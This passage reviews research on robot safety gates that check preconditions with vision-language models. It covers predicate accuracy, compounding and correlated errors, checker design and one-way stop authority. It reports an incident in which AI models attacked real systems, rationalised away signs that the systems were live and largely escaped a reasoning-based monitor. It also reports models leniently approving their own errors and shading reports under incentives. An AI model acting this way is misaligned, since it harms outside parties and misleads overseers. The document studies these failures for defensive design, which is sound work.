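These perfect scores are partly a consequence of how the tests worked. The gate read the true state from the simulator, and a violation meant breaking a rule in that same state, so correct software had to score perfectly. The tests can still expose programming errors, contradictory rules, and gates that are too slow or too strict, but not wrong truth values, because the simulator never supplied any.

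RoboGuard's tests are more informative about the quality of the rules, because an LLM writes new rules for each map. In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the share of successful attacks from 92.3% to 2.3%, or to 5.2% when the attacker could see how it worked. It also permitted all the safe tasks. The remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas, for example when the LLM had to infer that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of environments, preventing the LLM from reasoning step by step raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%.

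The same system did far worse in someone else's test. Obi and colleagues compared several systems on a set of 230 commands that experts had labelled as safe, unsafe or ambiguous:

| System | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) | Safe commands authorised (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 77 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 43 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 62 |

RoboGuard let through 39% of the unsafe commands in this comparison, compared with about 2% of the attacks in its own tests. The difference reflects which hazards the rules cover. Many household dangers, such as an unknown liquid in a bottle, don't obviously violate a general rule against harming people. Sensor quality can't explain the difference, because all the systems in this comparison read written scene descriptions. The comparison probably favours SafeGate, since the same team wrote the commands and the first version of its template library.

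SafeGate's weak point was ambiguous commands, where the right response is to ask for clarification. It asked in only 28% of these cases, while GPT-4o alone asked in 91%. SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a separate simulation, but a gate that blocked every task would have scored the same. Because SafeGate stopped these tasks before they began, the simulation did not test its runtime guards. Obi and colleagues tested the guards only on a real robot. They report that the guards "provided a useful runtime shield" but give no counts.

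A simple calculation separates the two sources of error. Let *c* be the share of hazards that the gate blocks when its information is correct, and *e* the share of those in which perception gives it a wrong value that hides the hazard. The gate then blocks

*c* × (1 − *e*)

of all hazards. RoboGuard's simulated result corresponds to *c* = 0.977. If perception hid 5% of the hazards, the gate would block 0.977 × 0.95 ≈ 93% of them, and the failure rate would triple from 2.3% to about 7%. A test with true state measures *c* and sets *e* to zero. Improving the rules can then never make the gate better than its perception.

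RoboGuard's test on the real robot is the only one of these that measured both together. RoboGuard blocked all 35 attacks, but with so few trials its true failure rate could be as high as 8%. The test wasn't designed to make the mapping software fail, and Ravichandran and colleagues consider it easier than their simulations, where they could create more difficult scenes.

Simulators could also help measure *e*. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, grades a robot's behaviour using safety predicates calculated from contacts, positions and other internal simulator data that the robot's control program does not receive. Researchers could grade a gate the same way, by having it judge `sealed(cup)` from camera images and comparing each answer with the simulator's. That would give an error rate for every predicate, although simulated images may be easier to judge than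 real ones.

### The case for explicit rules

There are still reasons to include the rules, even though these tests are missing. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a separate gate has two advantages over safety training inside the model: engineers can verify and update it on its own, and the model can't bypass it. Even a well-trained model may behave unexpectedly in a new situation, and without a gate, nothing checks its decisions before they reach the motors. The safety chip's results support this. On the real robot, an LLM that had to follow more than five rules on its own never obeyed them all.

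Engineers can also inspect explicit rules. A safety engineer who has never seen the LLM's code can read "the robot may hand over the cup only if it is sealed" and object that a sealed cup can still burn someone's fingers. If the robot hands over an open cup, the engineer can check whether the rule was missing or `sealed(cup)` had the wrong value. The engineer can fix a missing rule by adding it, and a wrong value by improving the lid detector or adding a second sensor. A single network that turns images directly into movements has no explicit rule or condition value to check.

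This advantage depends on having predicates that perception software can judge. Kapoor, Kapoor and Hammer (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, argue that the usual approach breaks down for robots that rely on cameras, because turning images into named statements requires additional neural networks, which are often brittle and may not capture the intended meaning. Their alternative compares a network's numerical summary of the current image with summaries of reference images. A rule can then require the robot to avoid scenes that resemble certain examples. No one has to define "sealed" in words, but someone still has to decide how close a resemblance must be to count, and an engineer can no longer see which fact was wrong.

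In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the explicit rules and adding a separate layer to check that the conditions for using them hold. They note that RoboGuard and the safety chip use information about the world to fill in rules, but never to decide whether the robot should be acting at all. The new layer would check that the lighting, sensors and surroundings are within the range for which engineers have certified the robot. In a dim corridor, for example, it might permit only slow movement. This could prevent some grounding errors by stopping the robot where its camera is unreliable. But "the light is good enough" is also a predicate, so judging it requires a sensor and a threshold.

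Engineers also need the right records to trace an error to a predicate. When SafeGate's monitor finds a violation, it stores the time, the action and the condition that failed, which makes a false block easy to investigate. A false permit produces no violation record, because the guard has passed. To find out why the robot handed over an open cup, engineers would need a log of the guards that passed, with each predicate's truth value and the image or reading behind it.

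## How accurately do vision-language models judge preconditions?

Just before a robot hands over a cup of hot coffee, its gate must check whether `sealed(cup)` is true. One option is to give a vision-language model (VLM) the current camera image and ask, "Is the cup sealed?" This doesn't require labelled pictures of lids, as training a classifier for the predicate would, and an engineer can add a new predicate by writing a sentence.

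### Turning preconditions into questions

*Grounding Classical Task Planners via Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents TPVQA, a system that uses a VLM to check preconditions before each action. The system inserts each precondition into a hand-written question template, so that `in_hand(plate)` becomes "Is the plate in a robot's hand?" The VLM answers from the robot's current image. If the answer is "no", the system can delete that precondition from the planner's state and make a new plan. After the action, it checks the effects in the same way.

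ViLBERT answered the precondition questions correctly only 53% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. When asked whether the whole action was possible, it was correct only 33% to 58% of the time. Questions about one visible fact, such as whether a plate is clean, seem to be easier for a model than questions about whether washing it succeeded. This is a reason to write preconditions out separately even where safety is not at stake.

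ViLBERT also gave contradictory answers, for example that an apple was both on the table and in the robot's hand. TPVQA therefore makes a new plan only if a majority of the preconditions appear to fail. An action with two preconditions can go ahead when one of them is false, even if the model answers both questions correctly, because one failure out of two is not a majority. The rule accepts false permits to avoid false blocks, but an interlock should do the opposite.

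A successor used GPT-4 in simulated homes where the robot's actions often failed. Zhang, Altaweel and colleagues (2024) report in *DKPROMPT* that the system completed 66.5% of runs on average over five tasks. It completed 53.0% when it checked only the effects of each action, and 41.5% when it checked only the preconditions.

DKPROMPT also has permissive defaults. The model can answer "skip" when it is unsure, which leaves the planner's state unchanged, so a precondition that held earlier still counts as true. The system treats predicates it cannot perceive, such as whether a container is full, as always true. It also assumes that only the robot's own actions cause unexpected changes, so it does not account for a person walking into the robot's path. These choices are reasonable for a robot that stores firewood in a simulator, where it can try again after a mistake.

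S3E, a 2025 system, queries a VLM about every combination of predicate and objects at every step. With ten objects, "next to" and "on top of" alone require 180 questions per step. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) describes a VLM that can use only predefined object types and predicates, paired with a simulator that predicts each action's effects.

### Stacking blocks and tidying homes

High accuracy on single questions doesn't guarantee that a robot can complete a task. Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), in *ViPlan*, built a benchmark that measures both. It has 75 block-stacking tasks, in which coloured blocks stand in columns, and 75 household tasks, in which a simulated robot puts away things such as books and groceries. Each set contains 25 simple, 25 medium and 25 hard tasks. The robot works as follows:

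1. The VLM answers a yes-no question about every predicate visible in the current image. For example, `(holding bowl)` becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?"
2. An ordinary planning program uses the answers to make a plan.
3. The VLM answers questions about each action's preconditions before the action, and about its effects afterwards.
4. If an answer differs from what the plan requires, the system returns to the first step.

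Merler and colleagues compared this with letting the VLM choose the actions itself. They screened 21 open models and tested the best five on four versions of each approach. On average, plans based on the VLM's predicates solved 46% of the block tasks but only 5% of the household tasks. When the VLM chose the actions, it solved 9% and 34%. Success also depended strongly on difficulty:

| Approach | Blocks (simple / medium / hard) | Household (simple / medium / hard) |
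|---|---|---|
| VLM judges predicates, program plans | 67% / 47% / 24% | 11% / 1% / 3% |
| VLM chooses actions | 22% / 6% / 1% | 58% / 27% / 18% |

Merler and colleagues repeated the test with blank images on one of the five models, InternVL3.5 38B. When the model chose actions in the household tasks, it solved 24% of them whether the images were real or blank. The goal, the list of actions and the written hints were apparently enough for it to guess a sensible sequence, so the household results do not mean that a VLM perceives a room better when it chooses the actions. When the same model judged predicates from blank images, it solved no tasks in either set.

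Two common remedies made little difference. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering changed the success rate from 47% to 44% for blocks and from 4% to 6% for household tasks. Giving the model its earlier answers after something had gone wrong resulted in rates of 47% for blocks and 5% for household tasks.

Using a newer model did not help much either. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, solved 12 of the 25 hard block tasks, while GPT-5.2, from December 2025, solved 9. With so few tasks, that difference could be due to chance. Both models solved 4 of the 25 simple household tasks and none of the other household tasks.

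Checking effects did make the robot resilient to failed actions, since a model that judges the predicates well can catch most failures. In an additional test with blocks, where each move had a 10% chance of failing, InternVL3.5 38B still solved 100% of the simple tasks, 88% of the medium ones and 68% of the hard ones, about as many as without failures.

### Accuracy for each predicate

The difference between blocks and homes comes largely from a few predicates. GPT-5.2 answered this share of the household questions correctly:

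| Question about | Simple tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding an object | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| One object on top of another | 84% | 94% | 94% |
| One object inside another | 67% | 94% | 88% |
| One object next to another | 52% | 64% | 73% |
| A container being open | 59% | 53% | 53% |
| An object being reachable | 49% | 42% | 63% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Even the strongest models scored below 90% on "next to", "open" and "reachable". The one exception was Qwen3-VL 8B, a small model, which reached 92% on "open" in the hard tasks when it reasoned step by step.

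Merler and colleagues attribute much of this to ambiguity. "Next to" has no sharp boundary, so the model's answer about a bowl 40 cm from a plate can differ from the simulator's even when both have the bowl's position right. "Reachable" has a special meaning in the planning rules, where moving to one object puts every other object out of reach, except the contents of an open container. A model that sees a cup beside the target may reasonably answer that the cup is reachable, which the system then treats as a sign that something has gone wrong.

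"Open" is less ambiguous, and errors in judging it are more worrying. In one example, the model concluded that an open window was closed because it judged that the panes were aligned with the frame and showed no gap. On a real machine, a switch on the frame that costs a few euros would detect whether the window is open. Similarly, the arm's geometry is a better basis for judging "reachable" than a photograph. A VLM is most useful for predicates that have no such sensor, such as whether a cloth is folded.

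Wording can also make a clear-cut fact hard to judge. In the block tasks, the strongest models were almost always right about which column was to the left of another. They did worse on `clear`, which the system translated as "Is the block the topmost of its column?" When it reasoned step by step, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, one of the weaker models, answered that question correctly 41% to 63% of the time and the "left of" question at least 96% of the time.

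A program could instead derive `clear` from answers to simpler questions, since a block is clear if no other block is on it. With six blocks, this takes five answers about `on`. If each is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only 90% of the time. Deriving `clear` therefore helps only if the model is much better at judging `on` than `clear`.

### How errors compound

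An episode in ViPlan can require up to 120 judgements. Errors compound over these answers as risk does over a shield's steps. If each answer is right with probability *a* and the errors are independent, the chance that all *n* are right is *a*^*n*:

| Accuracy per answer | 10 answers | 40 answers | 120 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 89% |

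A model that is right 99% of the time has only a 30% chance of answering 120 questions without an error. To have a 95% chance, it would need an error rate of about one in 2,300.

The block results show a similar pattern. In the simple tasks, Gemma-3 27B answered 96% of the questions correctly but solved only 20% of the tasks. InternVL3.5 38B answered nearly all the questions correctly and solved every task.

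However, the formula underestimates how often tasks succeed. In the hard block tasks, InternVL3.5 38B was right 98% of the time. If every task required 120 independent correct answers, it would have solved about 9% of them, but it solved 60%. Many episodes need fewer answers, and the robot can recover from some errors by making a new plan. Other errors have no effect, such as those on the "left of" and "right of" questions, which play no part in deciding whether a block can move.

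Errors are also not independent across repeated checks. Merler and colleagues set the models to give the same answer whenever they receive the same image and question. If a model wrongly judges that a window is closed, asking again before the action will normally produce the same mistake.

### False permits and false blocks

Combining several judgments affects the rates of false blocks and false permits differently. Suppose a gate requires three preconditions, and the VLM is wrong 5% of the time about each, independently and in both directions. If all three hold, the gate blocks the action unless the VLM is right about all of them, so the chance of a false block is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If exactly one is false, the gate permits the action only if the VLM is wrong about that one and right about the other two, so the chance of a false permit is 0.05 × 0.95², or about 4.5%.

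Adding preconditions therefore makes a single check stricter, but false permits still accumulate over many checks. If the robot proposes an action 50 times while one of its preconditions is false, the chance of at least one false permit is about 90%.

In ViPlan, Merler and colleagues measured accuracy separately for questions whose true answer was "yes" and those whose true answer was "no", but omitted the figures for brevity. They do report that Molmo and the AyaVision models tended strongly to answer "yes", while DeepSeek-VL2 tended to answer "no".

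A bias towards "no", like the rule that treats "unknown" as "false", is cautious only when a precondition requires something to be true. In ViPlan's household rules, placing an object in a container requires the container to be open, while opening a container requires it not to be open. A model that always answers "no" to "Is the cabinet open?" would block every attempt to put something inside and let the robot try to open cabinets that are already open.

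A model that always answers "closed" will have a good average accuracy if most cabinets in the test are closed, like a detector that always reports "clear" in a mostly empty zone.

Merler and colleagues describe how each type of error affects a task. When a model wrongly rejects a precondition, the planner may have no valid plan left. In one case, the model did not recognise that an orange block was on top of its column, and the episode ended. When a model wrongly accepts a precondition, the robot attempts an action that can't work and may repeat it indefinitely. An engineer would notice both types of error in a test, but only wrongly accepting a precondition could injure someone.

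### Using the model's probabilities

Forcing a "yes" or "no" answer discards information about the model's uncertainty. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes a system, RoVLaP, that keeps this information. The VLM can answer "true", "false" or "null", and the system reads the probability that the model assigns to each word. If "null" is the most likely, the system leaves its belief unchanged. Otherwise, it divides the probability of "true" by the sum of the probabilities of "true" and "false". For example, if "true" has a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, the result is 0.75.

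The system treats successive pictures as independent evidence, so three answers of 0.75 in a row raise a probability of 50% to about 96%. It then lists the most likely states of the world until their total probability reaches a threshold, and looks for a plan that works in all of them.

In one task, the robot has to bring a bowl to the sink, but the bowl is hidden in a closed cabinet. A VLM planning on its own treated the bowl as within reach and tried to grasp it. RoVLaP assigned some probability to the bowl being in the cabinet and opened the cabinet first, an action that works whether or not the bowl is inside.

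Azran and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on some of ViPlan's household tasks, without the hidden facts that ViPlan supplies. They left out the tasks on which the planning software did not reliably finish.

| Difficulty | Fixed yes-no answers | Probabilities kept |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40% | 87% |
| Medium | 21% | 57% |
| Hard | 0% | 67% |

The percentages correspond to 9 of 38 tasks with fixed answers and 27 of 38 with probabilities. The same model produced both results, and the difference is large even for a small test. In these tasks, at least, much of the trouble came from how the system used the model's answers.

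Part of the method would be unsuitable for an interlock. ViPlan's planning rules let the robot grasp an object only if it is reachable. Azran and colleagues' rules let the robot try to grasp any object, and the attempt has no effect if the object is out of reach. This makes it easier to find a plan that works in several possible states, and it is reasonable for a gripper because a failed grasp only closes on air. But a stamping press that closes when "guard closed" is false could injure someone.

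Azran and colleagues also prove that the chance of RoVLaP taking an action without having verified its preconditions for the true state is at most 1 minus the threshold, so a threshold of 95% allows up to 5%. But these probabilities come from the system's own belief, so the real risk is higher if the VLM is overconfident.

A second result gives conditions under which taking repeated pictures will lead to a plan that works. It assumes that in every picture where a fact is visible, the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, by at least some fixed margin. The proof implies that about 20 pictures of an unchanging scene are enough if there are 50 facts, each fact is visible in at least half the pictures, the model gives the correct answer a probability of at least 60% when the fact is visible, and the threshold is 90%.

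A single confident mistake about a visible fact violates the assumption, so being right on average is not enough. In ViPlan's simple household tasks, GPT-4.1 was right about "open" only 50% of the time. If it makes the same mistake in every picture, each new picture raises the system's confidence in a false conclusion.

### From task success to safety

ViPlan's success rates don't measure how often a VLM would let a machine hurt someone, because the simulator rejects any action whose preconditions are false, leaves the scene unchanged and reports the failure. A false permit therefore just delays the robot, and a model that blocks too many actions can score as badly as one that permits too many.

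The simulator also supplies facts that the robot can't see, such as what is inside a closed cabinet. A real gate would have to treat these as unknown or find another way to check them. In this respect, a VLM would do worse outside the benchmark.

In another respect, the benchmark is harder than a gate's job, because a planner needs a nearly complete description of the scene, while a gate needs only the few predicates in its rule. GPT-5.2 solved no hard household tasks but was right 98% of the time about whether the robot was holding something. That accuracy would be far too low for a "zone clear" predicate. ViPlan's household predicates describe only the robot and objects, so its results don't measure how well a VLM judges whether a person is in danger.

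These error rates may well be out of date. GPT-5.2 was a year old by December 2026, Azran and colleagues' September 2026 study used the even older GPT-4.1, and models have improved considerably since. The compounding formula and the need to measure false permits separately apply to any model.

A company that wants to use a current VLM in a gate would have to test it on its own predicates and camera images. The most important images are those in which the precondition is false, because only they can reveal false permits. If the VLM gave no wrong "yes" on about 300 independent images of this kind, the company could be 95% confident that the error rate on such images is below 1%, by the same calculation as for the robot arm's "clear" verdicts. The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the camera or the wording of the question.

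## What changes when the AI that proposes an action also judges its precondition?

Some robots use one vision-language model both to choose the next action and to judge whether its precondition holds. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes one such robot trying to grasp a box of pudding. The model judged that both fingers overlapped the sides of the box, closed the gripper and caught nothing. A side view, also available to the model, showed the box to one side of the fingers.

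That robot could try again, but interlocks exist for actions where trying again can't undo a mistake. An obvious improvement is to have another model check the first one's judgement. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistake.

### Errors that two models share

Suppose a VLM plans the coffee delivery and mistakes 5% of open cups for sealed ones. A second model checks `sealed(cup)` before the handover and makes the same mistake equally often. If their errors are independent, both misjudge 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of open cups. If the checker repeats 60% of the planner's errors, both misjudge 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%, twelve times as many. For redundant industrial sensors, Hauge and colleagues suggested a shared fraction of 15%.

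Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model has an error rate of 5%, the probability that both are wrong is 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The 3% in the example therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. The probability that both are wrong can never exceed the error rate of the more accurate model.

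Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation by having 15 open models judge statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". The average correlation between two models' answers was 0.25, and both models accepted about 13% of the false statements. At that correlation, two models that are each wrong 5% of the time would both be wrong about 1.4% of the time, nearly six times as often as if their errors were independent.

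Choosing a checker from a different model family helped little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activations, the correlation between models was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false statements that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with another way of reading the activations it was slightly higher across families. Each model's error rate matters at least as much as the correlation, so a more accurate checker from the same family can be the better choice.

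In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This figure measures something different from the 60% in the coffee example, because two wrong answers to a yes-no question always match.

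Adding more checkers has limited value for the same reason. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and using a different model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

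More encouragingly, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. If overlap means the errors two models share divided by all the errors either makes, then two equally accurate models would repeat roughly 28% to 34% of each other's errors. In the coffee example, both would be wrong about 1.4% to 1.7% of the time. These studies tested judgements about text, so a robot maker would have to measure the overlap for its own models and camera images.

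### Models that check their own answers

A model that checks itself tends to do worse than these pairs. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small VLMs answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. If the planner in the coffee example accepted its own errors at this rate, about 3.6% of open cups would pass.

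To test whether the models were simply lenient, Jin and colleagues had each one judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had produced them. After they adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had made the error itself. Medical images are a hard case, though, and in a further comparison the models accepted far fewer wrong answers about everyday images.

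Using a separate model as the checker doesn't remove the leniency. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) studied AI judges of agents that used websites, operated desktop programs or controlled a robot arm. Some judges caught only half of the failures, and they tended to approve flawed behaviour even when the agent ran on a different model.

A checker's average accuracy can be misleading. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checker may be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its proposer typically makes. A test of the checker should therefore use cases in which the proposer wrongly believed that the precondition held. This makes testing slower. If the precondition is that a cup is closed, and the proposer mistakes 5% of open cups for closed ones, collecting 300 of these errors takes about 6,000 open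 cups.

### A false condition that no independent check enforced

In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, in which an attack would have harmed nobody. But a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, so the precondition "this is a simulation" was false. Apart from the faulty configuration, the only safeguard for real systems was the models' own judgement of whether that precondition held.

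In the most serious incident, the model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. It saw many signs that the internet was real but explained most of them as features of an elaborate simulation. Anthropic later showed the outputs the model had received, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the evidence, but its earlier actions and conclusions affected how it interpreted what it saw.

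Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with changes. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not significantly change its actions. Telling it plainly that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. If the effect of written instructions fades this quickly, they are a poor substitute for an interlock.

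The model's reasoning also misled a second AI. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning along with its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in this incident, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. In another incident, however, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had mentioned the harm in its reasoning.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. A disconnected network enforces the precondition regardless of how the model judges it. Testing the connection from outside the model before each exercise could have revealed the configuration mistake.

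### Instructions that shape the report

An instruction can make a model report things that are not there. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, gave 12 language models a household task and a written list of the objects in the scene, and asked for a formal description of the goal. In one variation, the task required objects that were missing, such as "put soap into the washing machine" in a room that contained only a table and a plate. The models often included the missing objects anyway:

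| Model | Missing objects, ordinary task | Missing objects, impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 14B | 3.6% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 6.0% |

The percentages are shares of all objects the model mentioned. Poor vision can't explain the errors because the models received a correct list. Newer models probably do better, and the large difference between models in the table suggests this weakness is not inevitable. But the direction of the error is bad for a gate, because a request to use an object makes the model more likely to treat that object as present.

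Incentives can have a similar effect. In *Read, Then Shade?* (2026), a small VLM correctly reported what an image showed in 99 of 100 cases when it had no incentive to misreport. When it had an incentive to overstate the value, its reports rose by an average of 2.7 units, even for images that it had read correctly when asked directly. A robot's planner that reports whether the cup is sealed has a comparable incentive if its instructions reward it for finishing the delivery.

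AI judges are prone to the same error when they assess whether a task succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 AI judges on the instructions and recordings from 2,197 robot attempts. When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to report success, and longer reasoning didn't correct this. The best judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 0.77. On assembly tasks that depend on whether parts are touching, no judge exceeded 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

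### Scenes that mislead the judge

*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) found that 11 open VLMs often answered according to their expectations when an image contradicted them, and that they relied on the image even less when it was blurred. A dirty lens would therefore make a VLM more likely to report the usual "clear" when a person is lying on the floor of a robot cell that is almost always empty.

Warning the model about such errors may not help. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) reports that an optical illusion distorted models' answers even though the models contained accurate information about the image. Prompts that warned about the bias or asked the models to suppress it did not remove it.

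Writing in the scene can also mislead a VLM, because it reads words in an image as well as recognising objects. In 2021, OpenAI researchers put a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, classified the apple as an iPod. Similarly, the word "sealed" printed on a lid could influence a VLM's judgement of whether the lid is closed. The word would not affect a magnetic switch in the lid, although someone could fool the switch with a magnet.

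### Giving the critical predicate its own sensor

The most direct remedy is to measure the critical predicate with a sensor that is mostly independent of the AI. A switch in the lid doesn't depend on the camera, the instructions or the planner's reasoning, so its errors should be close to independent of the planner's. If the switch wrongly reports "sealed" for one open cup in 1,000 and the planner makes the same mistake for 5% of open cups, both will be wrong for about 0.005%. An ordinary sensor can therefore be a better second check than an excellent model that makes the same mistakes as the planner.

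The switch's signal has to go straight to the gate, because if the VLM reads the switch and passes on a summary, anything that can distort its report of an image can also distort its report of the switch.

The sensor must also be able to detect the difference between a met and an unmet precondition. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tested whether a robot's joint measurements can reveal failed attempts that it had recorded as successes. In simulation they could, but only through speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which are too small for a real robot's sensors to detect.

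Where no sensor exists, a checker that works on a different principle may help. *Verify2Act* (2026) adds a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, to a VLM planner. This raised the share of correct plans on a real robot from 93.3% to 100%. The VLM was already good at these tasks, and few scenes contained conflicting preconditions, so a harder test might give a different result.

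### Hiding the plan from the checker

Giving a checker the robot's reason for an action can bias it toward approving that action. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), which operates computer programs, gives its checker the current screen, the task and an explanation of the proposed step. Anthropic's results with and without the model's reasoning support leaving such explanations out. For a robot, a fixed program can look up which predicates an action requires, then ask the checker whether they hold without giving it the plan.

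However, Jin and colleagues found that hiding the proposed answer was not enough. When their models answered the medical question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. The two findings are consistent if the errors have different causes. Anthropic's model could recognise the evidence but discounted it in context, so removing the context helped. The medical models often misread the image both times.

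Narrower questions can reduce the second kind of error. Jin and colleagues' method identifies the visual detail on which the answer depends, has the model describe it without seeing either possible answer, and then compares the description with the answers. It lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. In the coffee example, a checker could describe what covers the cup's opening instead of judging whether the handover is safe. Andrade and colleagues had the judge write down what success would look like before it saw the whole attempt, which improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points.

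Another check that takes little compute is to ask both a question and its opposite. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is the cup sealed?" and "Is the cup open?", one answer must be wrong, and the gate can block the handover without identifying which. After correcting for models' tendency to say "yes", Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that models shared. The remaining shared errors produced no contradiction, as when both models answer that an open cup is sealed and not open.

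### Authority to stop but not to release

These remedies make the AI's judgement better, but a designer can also limit what happens when it is wrong. Under one-way authority, the AI can stop the machine but can't release it. Suppose the robot cell has both a conventional zone sensor and a VLM that watches the floor:

| Zone sensor | VLM | AI may only stop | AI may also release |
|---|---|---|---|
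| Clear | Clear | Arm moves | Arm moves |
| Clear | Person | Arm stops | Arm stops |
| Person | Clear | Arm stops | Arm moves |
| Person | Person | Arm stops | Arm stops |

The designs differ only when the sensor detects a person and the VLM doesn't. With one-way authority, the VLM can't start a movement that the sensor alone would have blocked. This holds even if the VLM is always wrong or an attacker controls it, so the designer can rule out additional false permits without knowing the VLM's error rate.

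Requiring both the sensor and the VLM to approve an action causes more false blocks. If the sensor needlessly stops the arm 1% of the time and the VLM independently does so 5% of the time, the arm stops needlessly about 6% of the time. *Pre-VLA* (2026) describes a separately trained network that checks a robot's actions before they start. It let through 2% of the invalid actions and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. Because most of the actions were valid, 28% of those it rejected were valid too. Needless stops at this rate could tempt workers to disable the checker.

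In many tasks, needless delays still do less damage than wrong releases. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) deliberately corrupted the signal that tells a robot's planner whether a step is complete. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false "done" signals made the planner move on too early and drastically reduced performance, while false "not done" signals had a moderate effect. However, the artificial errors were independent from one moment to the next. A real detector that keeps wrongly reporting "not done" could hold the robot up for a long time.

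One-way authority works only if the AI cannot release the machine indirectly, such as by redrawing the zone's boundary, raising the speed limit or changing the sensor's threshold. The company also has to keep the conventional sensor as good as it would be without the AI. If managers buy a cheaper sensor because the VLM also monitors the zone, the VLM's errors matter again. Stopping must also be safe, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight.

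### The cost of refusing the AI's judgement

AI can recognise hazards that no switch can detect, such as a child reaching for hot coffee or a worker whose sleeve has caught in the gripper. Suppose conventional sensors detect 90 of every 100 dangerous situations in a workplace, and a VLM recognises six of the other ten. Ignoring the VLM would leave ten undetected instead of four. One-way authority keeps all of this benefit, because the VLM only has to stop the machine.

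The harder cases are when the AI's knowledge would justify releasing the machine. A 2026 preprint describes a small robot arm that carries objects across a table. Simple image processing detects anything new on the table, and a VLM counts the human hands in the picture. If the VLM finds a hand (a "person" verdict), the arm has to keep a large distance and normally stops. If it finds none (an "object" verdict), the arm may pass closer and go around the obstacle. In one run, the required distance was 158 mm after a "person" verdict and 56 mm just after an "object" verdict. The required distance grows as an "object" verdict ages, because a hand could have appeared since the picture was taken.

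The researchers compared this with a rule that treats every obstacle as a person. Under that rule, the arm never moved while a box was in its way, so it never delivered its object when the box stayed there. With the VLM, the arm delivered in two of three runs and kept clear of the box in all three. A rule that used the latest verdict regardless of its age delivered in all six runs, but in one of them the tool entered the detected outline of the obstacle after the camera software had briefly lost track of it. There were too few runs to compare how safe the rules are.

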